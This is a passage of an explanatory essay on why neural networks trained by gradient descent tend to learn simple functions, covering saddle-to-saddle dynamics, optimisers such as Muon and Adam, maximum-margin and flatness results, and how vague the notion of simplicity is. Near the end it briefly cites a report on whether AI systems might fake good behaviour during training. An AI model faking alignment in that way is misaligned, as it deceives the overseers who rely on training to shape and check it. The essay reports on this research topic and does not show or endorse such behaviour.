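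Usually each output depends on a mixture of inputs, but one can still split the correlations between inputs and outputs into separate patterns, each of which pairs a direction in the inputs with a direction in the outputs. The strength of a pattern is its singular value, and the singular values in the example are 4, 2 and 1. Andrew Saxe, James McClelland and Surya Ganguli published the exact solution in 2014. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, give a short proof that assumes uncorrelated inputs of equal variance and very small starting weights that already line up with the patterns in the data. Assuming this alignment is less artificial than it looks, because small weights tend to line up with those patterns early in training.

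The network computes functions of rank 1, then 2, then 3, so its functions become more complex as measured by rank. But the pattern with strength 4 is no simpler than the pattern with strength 1, since each is a single multiplication. Gradient descent learns the strong patterns first, and the early functions are simple because they contain few patterns.

This order depends on the hidden layer. Without it, a single weight w connects each input to its output and changes at the rate s − w. A weight that starts at zero then covers 63% of the distance to its target s by time 1, whatever the value of s, so the network learns all three patterns at the same pace.

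### Spectral bias and other early evidence

Three well-known findings describe a similar order in nonlinear networks, each with its own measure of complexity. In 2019 Nasim Rahaman and colleagues trained ReLU networks on sums of waves and found that the networks fitted the low frequencies before the high ones, which they called spectral bias. That year Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues reported that a linear classifier could account for almost all the accuracy that neural networks gained early in training. Maria Refinetti, Alessandro Ingrosso and Sebastian Goldt found in 2023 that networks first tell classes apart by basic statistics of the images, such as the average value of each pixel and the correlations between pairs of pixels, and only later use relations among larger groups of pixels.

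*Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) summarises a good theoretical explanation for one setting. As a network's width goes to infinity, training becomes kernel regression, which fits data using a fixed measure of similarity between inputs, called the kernel. The kernel breaks any function down into components, and training learns each at its own rate. For common architectures, the fastest-learned components are simple. The error on each component shrinks exponentially from the start, so there are no plateaus. The kernel depends only on the architecture and on how the starting weights are drawn, so in this setting the architecture determines the order of learning, which is consistent with the Oxford group's view.

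A network's design also affects how strongly it is biased toward low frequencies. *SimBa* (2024), a paper on reinforcement learning, cites Fourier analyses in which ReLUs, normalization layers and skip connections helped networks learn low-frequency patterns first.

The kernel explanation does not cover networks used in practice, which have finite width and whose hidden layers change a good deal during training. It also cannot explain why the loss often stays flat for a long time and then drops suddenly.

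### One unit at a time

Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains a Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, extend the explanation for linear networks to other architectures. They measure complexity by the smallest number of hidden units the architecture needs to express the current function. Each stage of training raises this number, which means a higher rank in a linear network and more kinks, the places where the function's slope changes, in a ReLU network. In a convolutional network it means more pattern detectors, and in a transformer it means more attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text.

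Every point where a small network stops improving also exists in every larger network. Suppose someone trains a network with one hidden neuron until it can't improve, then adds 99 neurons whose incoming and outgoing weights are all zero. The larger network computes the same function, and its gradient is also zero, so it is stuck at that point, usually a saddle, even though it has enough neurons to do much better.

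Two neurons with identical weights receive identical gradients, so they remain identical. If 100 neurons fall into two groups of identical ones, the network behaves as if it had two neurons throughout training. In practice the neurons are only nearly identical, and the small differences between them eventually grow. On this account, training follows the path of a one-neuron network until it nears that network's stopping point, stays there until a small difference has grown, and then follows the path of a two-neuron network.

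Zhang, Saxe and Latham prove both facts for a general class of architectures, including deep ones. They also need to explain why only one or a few units break away at a time, but they derive an explanation only for certain two-layer networks. In linear networks, it happens because the strongest remaining pattern in the data grows fastest. In a simplified form of attention, it happens because the starting weights differ. A weight v in such a network grows roughly as dv/dt = v², so a small lead becomes a very large one. A weight that starts at 0.01 reaches 1 at time 99, when a weight that started at 0.005 has reached only 0.0099.

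These two mechanisms lead to different predictions. If all the patterns in the data are equally strong, a linear network should learn them all at once, but attention should still learn in stages. Widening the network puts the starting weights closer together, which should shorten the plateaus with attention but not in a linear network. Simulations agreed with all these predictions.

The account requires training to start near parameter settings that make the network behave like one too small to fit the data and, when it leaves a saddle, to follow a path on which only a few more units become active. Very small starting weights usually put training near such settings. Large random weights do not, and with them the loss usually falls smoothly. At intermediate sizes the plateaus are less distinct, but the network still learns functions roughly in order of complexity.

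Networks with tanh units often fail the first condition. Tanh is nearly a straight line close to zero, so small weights line up as they do in a linear network. But two tanh neurons with proportional weights are not equivalent to one larger tanh neuron, so nothing keeps the network near the next saddle. Zhang, Saxe and Latham conclude that tanh networks probably do not learn in stages in general. If they do not, even when their weights start small, then the loss of staged learning cannot explain why the Oxford group's tanh networks overfit when they started with larger weights, although larger starting weights would disturb the order of learning in many architectures.

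### Deep networks

Proofs for deeper networks and more general data cover the start of training, but not yet all of it. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) proves a simplicity bias in the early and middle phases of training for two-layer networks with small weights, without assuming anything about the structure of the data. Most earlier proofs required convenient data, such as two classes that a straight line can separate.

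Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, calculate how long a deep network stays near its first saddle. Suppose the first r layers start with weights of size ε and the others start at ordinary size. Up to a constant factor, the network then needs a time of

- 1/Γ if r = 1
- ln(1/ε)/Γ if r = 2
- 1/(Γ · ε^(r−2)) if r is 3 or more

where Γ measures how strongly the correct output correlates with the inputs. With ε = 0.01, the values that multiply 1/Γ are 1, about 4.6, 100 and 10,000 for one, two, three and four small layers. The total number of layers affects only the constant factors. Rawal and DeWeese fitted those constants on a few runs with MNIST digits, and the formula then predicted the other escape times closely, including those on CIFAR10 photographs.

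They also found an exception to learning one piece at a time. When a network with a single output learned a target made up of several nonlinear features, all the features left the first saddle together and grew in fixed proportions. Near its starting point such a network is almost linear, and a linear function with one output has only one direction to learn, however many features contribute to it. Zhang, Saxe and Latham likewise list linear networks with one output among their exceptions, because a single hidden unit can express any function such a network can compute. The strict order in the example with three multipliers therefore depends partly on its having three outputs.

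Rawal and DeWeese assume smooth units such as tanh. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2026) studies the directions in which training leaves the origin when the units are ReLUs. In the best of these directions, the largest singular value in layer ℓ is at least ℓ^(1/4) times the next largest. That is a weak guarantee of low rank, since the factor is only 2 in layer 16. The paper suggests that training then visits further saddles, but its theorem covers only the first escape. Kumar and Haupt (2025), in *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit*, call it an open problem to prove that deep networks move from saddle to saddle throughout training.

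### Removing the order with Muon

Researchers can also test the explanation by changing the optimiser so that the order disappears. Muon, an optimiser that Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024 to speed up training, removes the order as a side effect. It has become popular for training language models, and DeepSeek used it for V4.

Most of a network's weights form matrices, and the gradient for each matrix is a matrix of the same shape. This gradient splits into patterns, each with its own singular value, like the correlations in the linear example. An ordinary gradient step moves furthest along the patterns with large singular values. Muon sets all the singular values of the step to roughly 1, so weak patterns get about as large a step as strong ones.

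In the example with three multipliers, u and v now both grow at speed 1 until their product reaches s. Each multiplier therefore equals t² until it reaches its target at time √s. At time 1, all three multipliers equal 1. Those with targets 4, 2 and 1 finish at times 2, 1.41 and 1, so the weakest pattern is completed first. The function has rank 3 from the outset, and training avoids the saddles that slow gradient descent.

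Dragutinović and colleagues prove the result for a simplified Muon that equalises the singular values exactly and omits momentum, the running average of past gradients that the full version uses. They credit much of this analysis to earlier work by Bhavya Vasudeva and others. They also prove a similar result for a simplified form of attention, where gradient descent trains the heads one after another while the simplified Muon trains them all at the same rate.

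They then trained a small convolutional network on handwritten digits with one extra bright pixel in each image. The pixel's position depended on the digit, so the network could predict the label from either the handwriting or the pixel. During training, they tested the network on ordinary digits without the pixel and on images where the pixel was in the position for a different digit.

With SGD, the network relied on the handwriting alone for much longer. Its accuracy on images without the pixel stayed close to its accuracy on ordinary test images until it peaked. With the full version of Muon, the two accuracies diverged earlier. By the end of training, when the pixel and the handwriting indicated different labels, the SGD network followed the handwriting more often and the Muon network followed the pixel more often, although both had trained on the same data.

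When the pixel was dim, SGD reached a higher peak accuracy than Muon on images without it, but Muon overtook SGD as the experimenters made the pixel brighter. Their explanation is that SGD concentrates on the stronger feature, which helps when that feature is the handwriting and hurts when it is the pixel, while Muon learns both at once. Earlier papers had found that Muon did better on data with some rare classes, for much the same reason. Neither optimiser is better in general at avoiding this kind of shortcut.

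The evidence linking this experiment to the linear theory is only qualitative. Dragutinović and colleagues could not measure the strength of a feature inside the network, so they assumed that the strengths followed curves like those in the linear example. They then calculated how much the network should rely on each feature over time, and the measured accuracies had a similar shape.

Even so, the experiment does not fit well with the claim that SGD learns simple things first. A rule that checks where the bright pixel is has a much shorter description than a rule that recognises handwriting, yet at the standard brightness SGD learned to use the handwriting first. Making the pixel brighter strengthens its signal without shortening the rule's description. SGD learned the features in order of strength, as in the linear example. Simple features are often strong ones in real data, which may be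 why learning strong features first usually looks the same as learning simple ones first.

Sparse parity has a short description but is hard for gradient descent to learn. The function checks whether an odd number of k particular inputs are on and ignores all the others. When k is 2 or more, no single input is correlated with the output, so Rawal and DeWeese's Γ is zero and their theory gives no escape time. Singh, De Llanza and Buckley (2026), in *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories*, compare what a network needs to compute this function with what it needs to find it. If the k inputs are known, on the order of k hidden units are enough. The network must start with a much more varied set of hidden features to find those inputs among D inputs from gradients with a fixed amount of noise. The effective number of features required grows roughly as D^(k−1), which is 10,000 for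 3 relevant inputs out of 100, and is smaller when the gradients are less noisy.

This result applies to an idealised learner that receives noisy gradients, and Singh and colleagues treat ordinary training as a separate question. But the result shows that a function can be simple to compute and still hard to find by following gradients. A learner might therefore learn complicated internal features before it learns a simple function, the reverse of the order that "simple first" suggests.

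### When the order affects the final function

In the example with three multipliers, gradient descent and the simplified Muon both end at 4, 2 and 1, because only one linear function fits the data. The order of learning therefore makes no difference once training is complete. It matters only if training stops early or the early stages limit the later ones.

Stopping early changes the function that training returns. If gradient descent on the three multipliers stops at time 2.5, it returns a function that is practically of rank 1. Rawal and DeWeese point out that real training ends when the computing budget runs out, so the final model lacks anything the network has not learned by then. In the experiment with digits and pixels, stopping SGD at its peak would have given a network that relied almost entirely on the handwriting, while the final network relied partly on the pixel.

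Training to zero error can also amount to stopping early. Once the loss is zero, the gradient is zero and no further units become active. If a network adds units one at a time and a function with two units fits the data, training ends there, even if the network has hundreds. In simulations by Zhang, Saxe and Latham, wide networks of several designs ended training with functions that two units could express. The order of learning then leads to a simple function that fits the data perfectly, provided the starting weights are small and the network learns in stages.

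There is less evidence that early stages limit later ones. Nakkiran and colleagues reported in 2019 that networks kept the linear classifier they had learned early on, even when training continued to zero error. Kumar and Haupt proved that near certain saddles the smallest weights stay small for a long time and settle into a fixed direction. In their experiments, neurons whose weights had become practically zero near one saddle stayed that way until the next, so each new stage could use only some of the neurons. They could not prove that these weights stay near zero between saddles, and this finding concerns networks that start from small weights.

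The most direct evidence comes from another experiment by Dragutinović and colleagues, in which two optimisers fitted the training data perfectly but found different functions. The experiment used a linear network as a toy version of a model that handles several kinds of data, such as text, images and sound. The network had seven input sources and seven output domains. Each source encoded the numbers 1 to 4 differently, and the network had to map each number to the same target vector regardless of source or domain. Each source had its own input layer and each domain its own output layer, but all shared a hidden layer with 64 × 64 weights.

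During training, each source appeared with only two of the seven output domains, so the network saw 14 of the 49 possible pairings. The experimenters tested it on the other 35. The shared layer was large enough to memorise the 14 pairings separately. With SGD, the network also gave the correct outputs on the unseen pairings, whereas with the simplified Muon it learned only the 14 training pairings. The shared layer had a rank of about 4 after SGD, which matches the four numbers in the task, and a much higher effective rank after the simplified Muon.

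Dragutinović and colleagues explain the difference with an argument from earlier work by Saxe and others. A solution that all the pairings share receives gradient from each of them, so under gradient descent it grows exponentially faster than a solution for one pairing. It removes the error before the separate solutions can grow. Equalising the singular values removes this difference in speed, and which solution gradient descent finds then depends on other things, such as the random starting weights.

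They found a similar difference in a small two-layer transformer that learned to continue sequences stepping through the numbers 1 to 8 in a circle, such as 1, 4, 7, 2, 5 for steps of 3. The training data contained steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3, and the test was a step of −2. The transformer trained with SGD did nearly as well on −2 as on 2, while the one trained with the full version of Muon did badly on −2.

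Each comparison kept the architecture fixed, so the architecture cannot explain these differences, and they are also evidence against the sampling reading. The order of learning is a plausible cause but not the only one, because Muon's steps also differ from SGD's in other ways. Dragutinović and colleagues tried to restore an order in further runs with Muon. Presenting the data in a planned sequence did not help, but controlling the order in which the weights learned did, which supports the order as the cause.

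All of these experiments were small, each taking only minutes on a single graphics processor. Dragutinović and colleagues also note that nobody yet knows how to train very large models with plain SGD, because training becomes unstable. Plain SGD, which shows the clearest one-by-one order, is therefore not used to train today's largest models, and at least one of the optimisers that developers use instead weakens that order.

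## The view that the optimiser prefers some perfect fits to others

Suppose a model has two weights, w₁ and w₂, and one training example, with inputs (1, 2) and target 5. As in the earlier example with target 1, gradient descent from zero ends at the perfect fit with the smallest norm, which here is (1, 2). If we instead write w₁ as 10v₁ and train v₁ and w₂ from zero, the model can still compute the same functions, but the inputs that multiply the trained numbers become (10, 2). Training then ends at v₁ = 0.481 and w₂ = 0.096, or about (4.81, 0.10) in the original weights.

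Both models fit the example, but on the input (0, 1) the first outputs 2 and the second outputs about 0.1. Gradient descent found the smallest-norm answer both times, where the norm is that of the numbers training adjusts. In the second case it minimised v₁² + w₂², which equals w₁²/100 + w₂², so a large w₁ added little to the sum. Recording the first input in millimetres instead of centimetres would cause the same change.

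Adding a hidden layer changes the answer again. Suppose each weight is the product of two trained numbers, as in the linear network with three multipliers, and each product starts at one millionth. Each weight then grows in proportion to its current size and its input, so when w₁ has grown by some factor, w₂ has grown by the square of that factor. Training ends with weights of about (0.002, 2.499), so the first input has almost no effect on the output.

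| Numbers that training adjusts | Final (w₁, w₂) | What gradient descent minimises, at least nearly |
|---|---|---|
| w₁ and w₂ | (1, 2) | w₁² + w₂² |
| v₁ and w₂, where w₁ = 10v₁ | (4.81, 0.10) | w₁²/100 + w₂² |
| Two factors for each weight | (0.002, 2.499) | Sum of the absolute values |

The data and the available functions are practically the same in all three cases, so something about training must determine which perfect fit is reached. The optimiser is only partly responsible, because the result also depends on the weights' starting values and on how the weights enter the model, which is part of the architecture. Blake Woodworth and colleagues showed in 2020 that, in models much like the third one, larger starting weights shift the preference from the smallest sum of absolute values back towards the smallest ordinary norm. Someone who says that gradient descent prefers the simple answer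 has to say whether "simple" means small weights or few inputs, and in which parameters.

### Maximum margin

The best-known theorem of this kind, from *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017), concerns a linear classifier trained on data with labels +1 and −1 that some linear boundary separates perfectly. For each example, let m be the label times the model's output, so that m is positive when the classification is right. The usual loss, ln(1 + e^(−m)), keeps falling as m grows but never reaches zero, so the weights grow forever during training, though only their direction affects the classifications.

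Soudry and his co-authors proved that this direction converges to the maximum-margin direction, which leaves the greatest distance between the boundary and the nearest training example. After t steps the weights are

w(t) = ŵ · ln t + ρ(t)

where ŵ is the smallest-norm weight vector that gives every example an m of at least 1, and the remainder ρ(t) grows far more slowly than ln t. The result holds for any starting point and any sufficiently small step size. That is stronger than the smallest-norm result for squared error, which needs a start at zero.

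A well-classified example with margin m contributes to the gradient in proportion to e^(−m). An example with m = 5 therefore contributes about 148 times as much as one with m = 10 whose input vector has the same length. As the weights grow, the examples nearest the boundary come to determine the direction of the weight vector almost entirely.

Convergence is extremely slow. The loss falls roughly as 1/t, but the distance to the maximum-margin direction usually falls only as 1/ln t, so the distance left after a thousand steps halves only after about a million. Soudry and colleagues use this to explain why training can keep improving a classifier long after it has stopped making errors on the training data. A real training run may therefore stop a long way from the limit the theorem describes.

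The limit depends on the optimiser. Take a single example with inputs (1, 2) and label +1. Gradient descent moves the weights in the direction (1, 2). Sign descent, which uses only the sign of the gradient and changes every weight by the same amount, moves them in the direction (1, 1). Coordinate descent, which changes only the weight with the largest gradient, moves them in the direction (0, 1). Each method maximises a margin defined by a different measure of the size of the weights. Small changes to the model also affect the limit. Soudry and his co-authors point out that if a constant is added to the model as an extra input of 1 on every example, gradient descent also keeps that constant small, and so finds a different boundary from the standard maximum-margin one.

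The tie-breaking reading is strongest for linear models, because the theorem identifies the perfect fit that training approaches and other theory explains why that fit should do well. The survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) explains that standard bounds guarantee that classifiers with large margins generalise well. The guarantee is useful only if the data allow a large margin, which is again an assumption about the data.

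Less has been proved for deeper networks. According to *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2018), deep networks without ReLUs eventually approach the same direction when trained with an exponential loss. *The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) cites proofs that, for ReLU networks without constants, gradient descent approaches a point satisfying the first-order conditions for the maximum margin. There can be many such points, and some may be far from the best one. The proofs also use the margin relative to the size of the parameters, which doesn't directly measure how complicated the resulting boundary is.

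### Low rank and the failure of norms

Matrix completion means filling in a table from a few known entries, such as the ratings that some viewers gave to some films. One can model the table as the product of two matrices large enough to produce any table. When gradient descent starts from very small weights, it tends to fill the gaps so that the table has low rank. The mechanism is the same as in the linear network. Training may fit the known entries before the weaker patterns have had time to grow.

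In 2017 Suriya Gunasekar and colleagues conjectured that gradient descent finds the table with the smallest nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values. This would have made low rank another case of smallest norm. In 2020 Noam Razin and Nadav Cohen proved that no norm can explain every case, with an example small enough to check by hand. The known entries of a 2 × 2 table are

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
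|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | x (unknown) | 1 |
| Row 2 | 1 | 0 |

Setting x to zero gives a perfect fit with small entries. But every perfect fit has determinant x · 0 − 1 · 1 = −1, and gradient descent with very small steps cannot change the determinant's sign if the layers start out suitably matched in size. If the determinant starts positive, it must therefore stay positive. When the fit is nearly perfect, the entry that should be 0 is some small number ε and the two 1s are nearly right, so the determinant is about xε − 1, which is positive only if xε is greater than 1. When ε is 0.01, x must be above about 100, and x grows without limit as the error shrinks to zero.

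Every norm of the table therefore goes to infinity, although a perfect fit with a small norm was available. Meanwhile, one singular value grows and the other shrinks, so the table gets closer to rank 1. Gradient descent here favours low rank over a small norm. This rules out a general explanation in which training minimises a fixed norm of the function it learns, but not an explanation based on some other measure of complexity.

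### What finite steps add

Most of these proofs use very small steps. Real steps are large enough to matter, and David Barrett and Benoit Dherin worked out their leading effect in 2021. Gradient descent follows the slope at its current position for the whole length of a step, although the slope changes along the way. To a good approximation, it travels along the smooth downhill path of a slightly different loss,

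L + (η/4) · ‖∇L‖²

where η is the step size and ‖∇L‖² is the sum of the squares of the gradient's components.

One can check this with the loss w²/2 and a step size of 0.1. Each step multiplies w by 0.9. Over the same time, the smooth path on the original loss would multiply it by e^(−0.1), or about 0.9048. Adding the extra term, 0.025w², raises the slope from w to 1.05w. The smooth path then multiplies w by e^(−0.105), or about 0.9003, which almost exactly matches the real step's 0.9.

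The extra term steers training away from regions where the loss is steep. With squared error, the gradient is zero at every perfect fit, so the extra term is zero there too and does not favour one perfect fit over another. It can affect which one training reaches only by changing the path that training takes.

Finite steps also make some perfect fits unreachable in practice. With step size η, each step near the bottom of a valley with curvature c multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηc. If ηc is greater than 2, the distance grows and training cannot settle there. A step size of 0.1 therefore rules out valleys with curvature above 20.

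The smallest example has two parameters, a and b, that should multiply to 1, with loss (ab − 1)²/2. The curvature at a perfect fit is a² + b². It is 2 at (1, 1) and about 100 at (10, 0.1), so gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 can settle at the first but not at the second. Both settings compute the same function, because ab = 1 in each, so the optimiser's preference for flat regions does not affect what the model does here.

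### Batch noise and flatness

SGD's small batches also add random noise. In 2021 Samuel Smith and colleagues, including Barrett and Dherin, extended the calculation to SGD. In the extra term, the average squared gradient of the individual batches replaces the squared gradient of the whole set. This adds a penalty on differences between the batches' gradients, which are larger when the batches are smaller. But at a perfect fit with squared error, every example has a gradient of zero, so both the noise and the penalty are zero.

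The popular account is that batch noise shakes the parameters out of narrow valleys and leaves them in wide ones, which generalise better. Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber argued in 1997 that flat regions generalise better. Nitish Keskar and colleagues revived the idea in 2017 when they found that training with large batches, which have less noise, ended in sharper regions and gave worse results on new data. Others argue that noise produces sparsity. Pierfrancesco Beneventano, Andrea Pinto and Tomaso Poggio reported in 2024 that small-batch SGD shrinks the first-layer weights of irrelevant inputs towards zero, while plain gradient descent needs an explicit penalty to do the same.

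The example with a and b illustrates the main objection to flatness as a measure of simplicity. Laurent Dinh and colleagues proved in 2017 that the rescaling of ReLU layers described earlier can make a flat solution as sharp as one likes. We therefore can't predict from sharpness alone how well a function will do on new data.

Defenders of flatness have two good replies. First, training doesn't rescale layers arbitrarily. In the two-parameter example, gradient descent with very small steps keeps a² − b² constant, so if a and b start equal, they stay equal and end at the flattest perfect fit. Sharpness could therefore still be informative about the solutions that training reaches from ordinary starting points. Second, researchers can remove the effect of rescaling by measuring sharpness relative to the size of the weights, as adaptive sharpness does.

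Recent evidence counts against even the corrected measure. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* compares how well several measures track the generalisation gap, which is training accuracy minus test accuracy. Its own measure, effective degree, is calculated by fitting a polynomial to a network's output along a straight line between two inputs, then adding up the sizes of the coefficients, each weighted by its degree. Across 27 training configurations of a ResNet18, a common image network, on CIFAR10, effective degree tracked the gap better than either ordinary or adaptive sharpness, even with each sharpness measure reported at its best setting. Networks with larger weights tended to have smaller gaps, the opposite of what a preference for small norms would suggest.

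They also tested CLIP, a model trained on images and captions, in versions that others had fine-tuned on ImageNet. Among the versions trained on blends of images, the flatter ones had larger gaps by both measures of sharpness. The researchers who made this comparison had invented a rival measure, but the reversal is consistent with earlier findings by other groups. Flatness may accompany good generalisation in one family of networks and poor generalisation in another, so it can't be the general reason SGD works.

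Another objection is that networks can perform well without batch noise, at least on CIFAR10. In 2022 Jonas Geiping and colleagues trained networks on that dataset using the full training set at every step, which removes the noise. With explicit regularisation, they matched a strong SGD baseline. But part of that regularisation was a penalty on the size of the gradient, modelled on the calculations above. The result is compatible with the idea that SGD benefits from such a penalty, and it shows another way to get the benefit.

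### SGD against Adam

Adam is the usual optimiser for language models. It keeps running averages of each parameter's gradient and squared gradient, then divides the first average by the square root of the second. Adam therefore changes parameters with small gradients about as much as those with large gradients. Without the averaging, Adam is the same as sign descent.

Vasudeva and colleagues, in a paper presented at NeurIPS 2025, compared gradient descent and sign descent on a simple classification problem. One class forms a single cluster of points on the left, and the other forms two clusters on the right, one above the other. A vertical line separates the classes fairly well, but the best boundary bends around the left-hand cluster. They proved that gradient descent on a two-layer ReLU network lines up every hidden unit with the horizontal axis, so the network learns the straight boundary.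 Under sign descent, the units point in three directions and the boundary bends.

The proof requires unlimited data, fixed output weights and a loss that rewards ever larger outputs. The clusters also overlap, so no boundary fits perfectly, and the theorem isn't strictly about a choice among perfect fits. The practical difference on this problem was small. In a run with 5,000 examples and 1,000 hidden units, full Adam was 0.32 percentage points more accurate than gradient descent.

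The differences were much larger on data with a shortcut. In one test, a small network learned to tell handwritten zeros from ones and twos. In training, every zero had a red patch in the corner and every other digit had a green one. The experimenters swapped the colours at test time. The network trained with SGD got 66.6% right, against 86% for Adam. The SGD network agreed with a linear classifier on 95.5% of the test images and the Adam network on 84%. This is direct evidence that SGD had learned a function closer to linear. The SGD network also had generally smaller margins on the training images, so the maximum-margin theorem is a poor guide here to which optimiser finds the larger margin.

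In the Dominoes test, each image had a handwritten digit on top and a photograph of a car or truck below. The photograph always matched the label, and the digit matched it 95% of the time. The table shows percentage accuracy on the worst-performing group of images.

| Test | SGD | Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Original images | 0.81 | 14.17 |
| Digit blacked out | 1.66 | 20.63 |
| After retraining only the last layer on balanced data | 71.04 | 84.66 |

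The last row measures how much the hidden layers had learned about the photographs, whether or not the network used it. Adam did better on all three measures, so it weakened the preference for the shortcut. But both networks still relied overwhelmingly on the digit on the original images, since guessing would give 50%.

Another test used 50 yes/no inputs. A complicated rule on eight of them always gave the label, while a single input only correlated with the label. Test accuracy was 89.58% for SGD and 97.87% for Adam. Adam also did better on the worst group in four standard image and text datasets where an irrelevant cue, such as the background behind a bird, often predicts the label.

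This is good evidence that the optimiser can determine which of two usable features a network relies on, but weaker evidence that SGD always favours the simpler one. In the experiment with handwritten digits and a bright pixel, Dragutinović and colleagues found that networks trained with SGD could also rely on the pixel less than those trained with Adam. Vasudeva and her co-authors note that a preference for simple features can help on ordinary test data, and they do not recommend Adam in general. Still, if SGD and Adam favour different functions, results about SGD may not carry over to language models, most of which are trained with Adam or a similar optimiser.

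### Whether training forgets its starting point

If training only sampled from the prior, or only moved to the nearest perfect fit, its results should depend on the distribution of the starting weights. Das, Beneventano and colleagues measured this dependence in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (May 2026). They trained ResNet-9, a small image network, on CIFAR10 with starting weights at 25 scales, the largest 25 times the smallest. They used five optimisers, five batch sizes and ten random seeds for each combination, for a total of 6,250 runs.

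With a batch size of 128 and a small step size of 0.001, SGD reached at least 99.5% training accuracy at every scale of starting weights. Its test accuracy fell from 85.0% with the smallest starting weights to 58.6% with the largest, a spread of 26.5 percentage points before rounding. The spread was 4.3 points for Adam and 4.0 for Muon.

Das and colleagues explain the pattern with the two-parameter model. Very small steps keep a² − b² constant, so the final parameters depend on the starting ones. If training starts at (3, 0), it ends with a² + b² at about 9.2, while a start with a = b ends at 2. Finite steps change a² − b², but only in proportion to the square of the step size. The part of the change due to batch noise is also inversely proportional to the batch size. For SGD, they therefore measure training by adding up the squared step size divided by the batch size over all steps, instead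 of counting passes through the data. The table gives this sum for their runs without explicit regularisation, ignoring the gradual reduction of the step size in the 300-pass runs.

| Batch size | Step size | Passes through the data | Sum of η²/b | Spread in test accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.001 | 300 | 0.0007 | 26.5 |
| 128 | 0.001 | 5,000 | 0.012 | about 26 |
| 16 | 0.001 | 300 | 0.05 | 22.8 |
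| 128 | 0.01 | 300 | 0.07 | 23.8 |
| 16 | 0.001 | 5,000 | 0.8 | 21.9 |
| 16 | 0.01 | 300 | 4.7 | 9.7 |
| 128 | 0.1 | 300 | 7.3 | 8.1 |
| 16 | 0.1 | 300 | 470 | 4.5 |

The spread stays above 20 points until the sum reaches about 1, then drops sharply. Training for 5,000 passes made hardly any difference at the small step size. Several rows, including both long runs, come from a single random seed, and the runs in the last row reached only about 91% training accuracy, so they were not perfect fits. Even so, the overall pattern is hard to reconcile with a fixed preference inherent to SGD. The preference depends on the step size, the batch size and the length of training together.

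An explicit penalty on large weights worked better than any of these. With a step size of 0.01 and a strong enough penalty, the spread fell to 0.3 points at both batch sizes. A standard recipe for training such networks combines a large step size, momentum, a weight penalty and randomly altered images. At batch size 128, it reached 94.2% from both the smallest and the largest starting weights. Adam, with the same alterations to the images but no weight penalty, reached about 89%. The best recipe therefore relied partly on a weight penalty that people deliberately added, which is not implicit regularisation.

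Das and her co-authors conclude that the simplicity bias that matters in practice comes from regularisation during training, not from the parameter-function map at the start. Their experiment may not support ruling out the map. The networks use batch normalisation, which brings each layer's signals to a standard size. If a normalisation step follows every convolution, as it usually does in a ResNet, multiplying the convolution weights by 25 leaves the starting function almost unchanged, so all the runs would have had nearly the same prior over functions.

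The scale of the weights does change the effect of each step. In a normalised network, making the weights 25 times larger makes their gradients 25 times smaller, so an SGD step changes the weights by a proportion 625 times smaller. The size of Adam's steps doesn't depend on the size of the gradient, so the proportion is only 25 times smaller, which could explain much of Adam's advantage. A weight penalty shrinks the weights, so each later step changes them by a larger proportion.

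If this explanation is right, the experiment provides little evidence about whether training erases the architecture's bias, but it seriously undermines the claim that the architecture's bias is nearly all that matters. Networks with almost the same prior, the same data and almost perfect training accuracy differed by 26 points in accuracy on new images, depending on how far each step moved them. Das and her co-authors did not measure complexity, so we don't know whether the better networks had learned simpler functions.

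## The view that the claim is too vague to support conclusions

Das and her co-authors would have had to choose a measure of simplicity to find out whether their better networks had learned simpler functions, and their answer could have depended on which one they chose. In *Scheming AIs*, a 2023 report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training, Carlsmith called discussions of this topic "problematically vague" because writers often don't specify which notion of simplicity they mean or in what sense SGD selects for it. He found some versions of the claim plausible and did not argue that it is false. But the versions differ enough that evidence for one may count against another.

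### Program length, parameter count and prior probability

Carlsmith takes one notion of simplicity, which he calls re-writing simplicity, from Evan Hubinger. The algorithm that a network's weights carry out is simpler in this sense if it can be re-written as a shorter program in a language such as Python. This is close to Kolmogorov complexity, but K(f) depends on the shortest program for the function, while re-writing simplicity depends on the algorithm the network uses. A network that had memorised a function row by row would need a long program even if the function had a short one. The re-writing also has to be more abstract than the network itself, or the program would just be a list of weights.

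Parameter simplicity depends instead on how many parameters the network uses to encode the algorithm. Carlsmith mostly uses this notion because it doesn't require choosing a programming language and concerns a resource that SGD actually has to work with. He leaves open exactly how to measure it.

The two notions can come apart even on small functions. Majority outputs 1 when at least four of seven bits are 1, and parity outputs 1 when an odd number of them are. In Python, with the bits in a list x, these are

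sum(x) > 3  and  sum(x) % 2

which are both ten characters long. A ReLU network with one hidden layer can compute majority with a single hidden unit and nine non-zero parameters. For parity, the output has to go up and down as the number of 1s rises from 0 to 7. The obvious construction takes seven hidden units and 63 non-zero parameters.

Trivial simplicity is the habit of calling a hypothesis simple merely because it is probable. Carlsmith's example is a murder in a town of a thousand people, all equally likely to be guilty. If half of them are men, "the murderer is a man" has a prior probability of 50%, and establishing it takes one bit of evidence, which is enough to halve the possibilities. "The murderer is a man with brown hair and a dog" might fit 25 people. Establishing that would take about 5.3 bits, so it counts as less simple. Occam's razor, the principle that simpler hypotheses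 are more likely, is a real claim about the world only if we can tell which hypotheses are simple independently of how probable they are.

A related mistake is to call a set of outcomes simple because it is large. About 94% of the 2^128 truth tables on seven input bits have between 54 and 74 ones. A table chosen uniformly at random is therefore very likely to have roughly half ones, but almost every table in that set needs about 128 bits to describe.

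### The choice of language

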